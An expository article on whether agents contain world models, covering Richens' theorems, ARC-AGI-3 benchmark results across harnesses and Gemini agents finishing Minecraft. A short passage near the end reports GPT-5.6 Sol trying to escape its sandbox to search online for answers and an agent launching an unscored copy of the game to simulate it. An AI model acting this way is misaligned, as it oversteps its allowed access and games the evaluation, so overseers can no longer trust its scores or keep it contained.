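Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their players failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities fairly accurately, and its average error shrank in the way the theorem would suggest as the players learned to achieve deeper goals.

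A second theorem covers players that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such a player always makes the best choice, it may be impossible to infer from its choices how likely any transition is. For example, a player with one pull to open a door only needs to know which of two levers is more likely to open it, not how likely either one is to do so.

The theorems classify players by the goals they can achieve, not by how they choose their moves, so they are not specifically about reactive players. DQN is reactive, but its values include rewards many moves away. In principle, a huge table with a move for every situation and every goal could meet the conditions of the first theorem without working out anything about the future during play. Its entries, taken together, would contain enough information to reconstruct the model.

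Richens and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the result shows the policy contains a model but not that the player uses it to plan. Showing that the player plans with the model takes other evidence, such as the edits that changed the Sokoban network's route. The first theorem also doesn't cover a player with only one goal, such as winning at chess.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to players that choose at random and to games with hidden states. For random players, the failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise a player could toss a coin between the two bets and reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for depth 101 in the earlier example.

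The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Its goals refer to the true state of the game, so a player can achieve one without noticing. The goals also have no time limit, so a player can eventually reach every state it needs by moving at random, and it needs its knowledge of the game only to choose the better bet at the start. If the goals referred to what the player sees, and every state looked the same, a perfect player wouldn't need to know anything about how the game works.

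Coping with a changed world takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a lamp and a bell always come on together. A player that wants either of them only needs to know which actions turn on the pair. If someone cuts the wire between them, the player also needs to know whether the lamp triggered the bell or the other way round. Richens and colleagues point out that a model can predict every transition in the original game correctly without containing this information.

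## How do language models fare in games whose rules they must discover?

In March 2026, the best language model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that come without instructions. By December, another had scored 100%. Stronger models account for much of the improvement, but the software around a model also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored from 13% to 99% on the same 25 games, depending on what it could remember and which tools it had.

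MuZero also had to learn how its games worked, but it had up to 20 billion frames of practice. In ARC-AGI-3, a person typically finishes a whole game in about 700 moves, and a program that needs many more gets a low score.

### The games and the score

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes abstract, turn-based games that avoid language and outside knowledge. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) says that at each step the player gets a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colors and a list of legal actions. The player has to work out which cells form objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

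Suppose action 4 moves a blue square one cell to the right. The player uses it three times, but the fourth time the square doesn't move. There may be an invisible wall, or the square may have run out of moves. The grid looks the same in both cases, so the player has to try something else to find out. The rules are in effect a hidden part of the state. A strictly reactive player responds only to what it currently sees, so it can't collect evidence about them, just as it couldn't use the sign in the corridor.

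The score, *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, compares the number of actions a player takes to complete each level with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline is the median number of actions among those who finished the level. Later levels count for more. In one six-level game, completing only the first level earned at most 4.76%, or 1/21, which is consistent with weighting the levels from 1 to 6.

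A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. People can solve every game, but few would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The public set has 25 games with 183 levels in total. There are also a semi-private set and a fully private one. ARC Prize intended the public set as an easier demonstration, and models released after March may have been trained on those games. Scores from different sets are therefore not interchangeable, though news reports often mix them.

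### From 0.51% to 100%

A *harness* is the software that connects a language model to a game. It shows the model the grid, sends the model's moves to the game and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and includes no tools. Since September, ARC Prize has also reported results with a *provider adapter*, which uses the company's own method of preserving the model's reasoning between moves.

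The table shows official scores. The March and July figures are from Zeng and colleagues, and the May figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The source for August is *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the December results but doesn't name the test set, which is presumably the semi-private one, as in the other rows.

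| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The early models often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule behind it. ARC Prize reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the models also mistook the games for ones they already knew. Sometimes they finished a level without learning anything that helped on the next.

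### What GPT-5.6 Sol was forgetting

A language model's weights don't change during a game, so anything it learns about the rules has to stay in text it can still access. Memory and learning were separate for MENACE, but a model playing ARC-AGI-3 loses what it has learned when its conclusions are no longer in that text.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every action because the official harness discarded its private reasoning. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning that had led to them.

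The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit fits about 42 full grids of 4,096 cells, while the longest level in the public games takes people 578 actions.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

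ARC Prize later made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At equal reasoning effort, the adapter raises the score by 36 to 81 points. With the adapter, the score hardly changes as effort increases, while in the standard harness it generally rises. This makes sense if a model with little memory has to spend most of its effort reconstructing what it already knew. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

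The 61-point gain in the first row is surprising. If Astra writes no private reasoning at that setting, there is none to preserve, so the gain must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. A good record of what happened would then matter more than the preserved reasoning.

Neither comparison includes a player with no memory. Even in the standard harness, Astra could carry notes forward, which it wrote in a compact code. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Another lists, in order, three changes to make to a machine's parts, so Astra was also storing plans. Part of its lead over earlier models in the standard harness may come from choosing better notes, so even the scores in this column may not measure reasoning alone.

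### Schema turns each game into a program

Zeng and colleagues gave the model a more explicit way to predict. In their harness, Schema, the model decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that computes what each action does to the objects, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and corrects it where its predictions are wrong. It uses the program to look for a series of actions that reaches the goal.

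Trying out a plan inside the program doesn't count toward the score. With five possible actions there are 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of six moves, and a program can check all of them before the player makes one real move.

Checking a program against past moves can't always show whether its rules are right, however. In the example with the blue square, a program with an invisible wall and a program with a three-move limit both reproduce all four moves. Only a new experiment can distinguish them, and it uses up an action.

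Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues replayed every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and kept the better result.

Zeng and colleagues compare these scores with Sol's 13.33% in the official harness. But Schema gave Sol a better memory, the ability to run code and an explicit model of the game all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

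### Does the model need to write a simulator?

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated some of these effects. Rodionov had built an earlier system much like Schema, and took it apart into four versions:

1. The model keeps written notes on how the game works.
2. It must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and code that plans with it.
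3. It also gets regular prompts to simplify the program, for example by replacing special cases with a general rule.
4. It also gets tools that replay every recorded attempt in the program. The program has to reproduce each grid exactly, cell by cell.

All four versions could write and run code, and they kept their conversation and files throughout a game. The table gives their scores on the public games. Rodionov tested GPT-5.6 Sol later, with a slightly improved harness and only two of the versions.

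| Language model, effort | Notes | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | | | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | | | 98.8% |

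Requiring a program by itself lowered the score by about 2 points, averaged over the first four rows. The complete fourth version scored about 7 points more than notes alone and came first in every row. By comparison, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about 24 points, and raising the effort from high to extra high added about 14.

The fourth version also used roughly two to three times as many tokens as notes alone, weighted by price, but it took fewer actions. At maximum effort, Sol completed all 183 levels in 7,758 actions with the checked program and 10,111 with notes, compared with a human baseline of 17,135.

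Each version played each game only once, so differences of a few points may be luck. In one game, the fourth version with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.76%, while the notes version scored 90.56%. A single failure of that size lowers the 25-game average by more than 3 points, which is more than the gap between most of the versions in that row.

Rodionov calls this kind of failure tunnel vision. In a run that isn't in the table, the fourth version spent 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61. A player with a wrong model of the game can keep making plans that should work according to that model, and the plans don't show what it has overlooked. Rodionov later added a prompt to reconsider the evidence and form a new hypothesis, used when the language model failed after spending more than 50 further actions on a level. The score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, though Rodionov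 had also made the game software faster.

### One language model in six set-ups

The version with notes did so well partly because it could write small programs at any point. In August, the developer Jeremy Berman tested how much a model could do with this freedom. Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a computer, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far, but didn't suggest that it write a simulator or a search program.

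Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games and wrote 269 programs totaling about 12,700 lines. It wrote code to interpret the grid in all 25 games and search functions in 23, but full simulators in only nine. The ifeng article compares the 96.2% with the model's official score of 30.2%, but the official games are harder, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the computer.

Berman also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same set-up, which makes it possible to compare six results for one language model on the same public games:

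| Set-up | Runs code | Must write a simulator | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness | No | No | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, history compacted | No | No | 38.3% |
| Berman's computer and log | Yes | No | 73.7% |
| Rodionov's notes version | Yes | No | 92.3–96.0% |
| Schema | Yes | Yes | 95.4% |
| Rodionov's checked program | Yes | Yes | 98.8–99.0% |

Better memory raises scores by 25 points. Set-ups that can run code score a further 35 to 58 points higher, although they also differ in their instructions and in how they store the history. Requiring a simulator and checking it adds only 3 to 7 points in Rodionov's matched tests, where there was little room left for improvement.

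The third and fourth rows show why smaller gaps should be interpreted cautiously. Both set-ups gave Sol a computer and a record of the game, and neither required a simulator, yet their scores differ by about 20 points. Rodionov's prompts may have helped, and luck may also have contributed to the difference.

The experiments show that a capable language model doesn't need instructions to maintain a complete simulator. The table doesn't show that prediction hardly matters, because no version tested was unable to predict. Opus 5 wrote a search function for nearly every game without being asked, and a search function contains a model of at least part of the game, since it has to work out where a move leads.

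Astra behaved in much the same way in a harness called PRO-LONG, which gives the model a sandbox for running its own code. ARC Prize found that in a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added combat rules and a model of how the patrols move. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that the PRO-LONG method of keeping the history in a searchable log scored about as well as Schema while using a fraction of the tokens. So a good record may be enough for a strong model to build whatever predictive tools a game requires.

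A model that is given a computer can also use it to cheat. According to the ifeng article, in seven of Berman's 25 sessions Sol tried to get out of its sandbox to look for answers online. In an early version of Rodionov's system, an agent apparently started a second copy of the game to use as an unscored simulator, which would have given it an exact model of the game without it having to learn any rules. Rodionov blocked this before running the experiments in the table.

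The ARC Prize contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, is the most useful check on the public scores because its games are hidden and the programs run without internet access. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. The entry tested hypotheses with short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits many design choices rather than any single one.

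### How much came from stronger language models?

Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra roughly separates the effect of memory from that of model strength, because both played at maximum effort with their reasoning kept and their history compacted. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Astra scored 98.6% on the semi-private ones. The semi-private games are supposed to be harder, so the 60-point gap probably understates the difference between the models. In the standard harness, their scores on the semi-private games differed by 55 points.

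Better memory raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 36. On these figures, the stronger language model contributed more than the better memory, but Astra needed both to get close to 100%. The gains also depend on each other, because memory helps little if a model can't work out the rules, and a model that loses its conclusions after every move can't build on them.

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. This efficiency is hard to explain by trial and error alone, since every failed attempt adds to the action count.

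These games are easier to predict than many others because they have fixed rules and no chance. A correct program therefore stays correct for any number of moves, an advantage that poker players and robots don't have.

### Programs and deaths in Minecraft

In October 2026, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 finished Minecraft in 27 hours. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

Language models playing Minecraft had less to discover than a player of ARC-AGI-3, because they learn from online text, which describes Minecraft's rules at length. DreamerV3 had to find out by trial and error that a stone pickaxe comes before an iron one, whereas a language model can plan that order before its first move.

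The number of programs doesn't show how far ahead the agents looked. A program that collects wood, builds a table and makes a pickaxe is a plan, while one that eats when the player is hungry and hits back when attacked is a set of reactions, much like Pengi's.

The agents died about once for every five programs, which suggests that their predictions often failed or that they didn't try to predict. An agent may reasonably accept that rate in Minecraft, where a player who dies can usually return to the same world and keep whatever it has built. Lumine 2's story games are similarly forgiving, but in ARC-AGI-3 the actions in a failed attempt still count.

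The totals also don't show how much the agents learned from dying, because some deaths may have led to a better program and others to a simple retry. One test would be to give the finished programs to four new agents in a new world. If the new agents died much less often, the first team had probably learned something from its failures that it could write into the programs.
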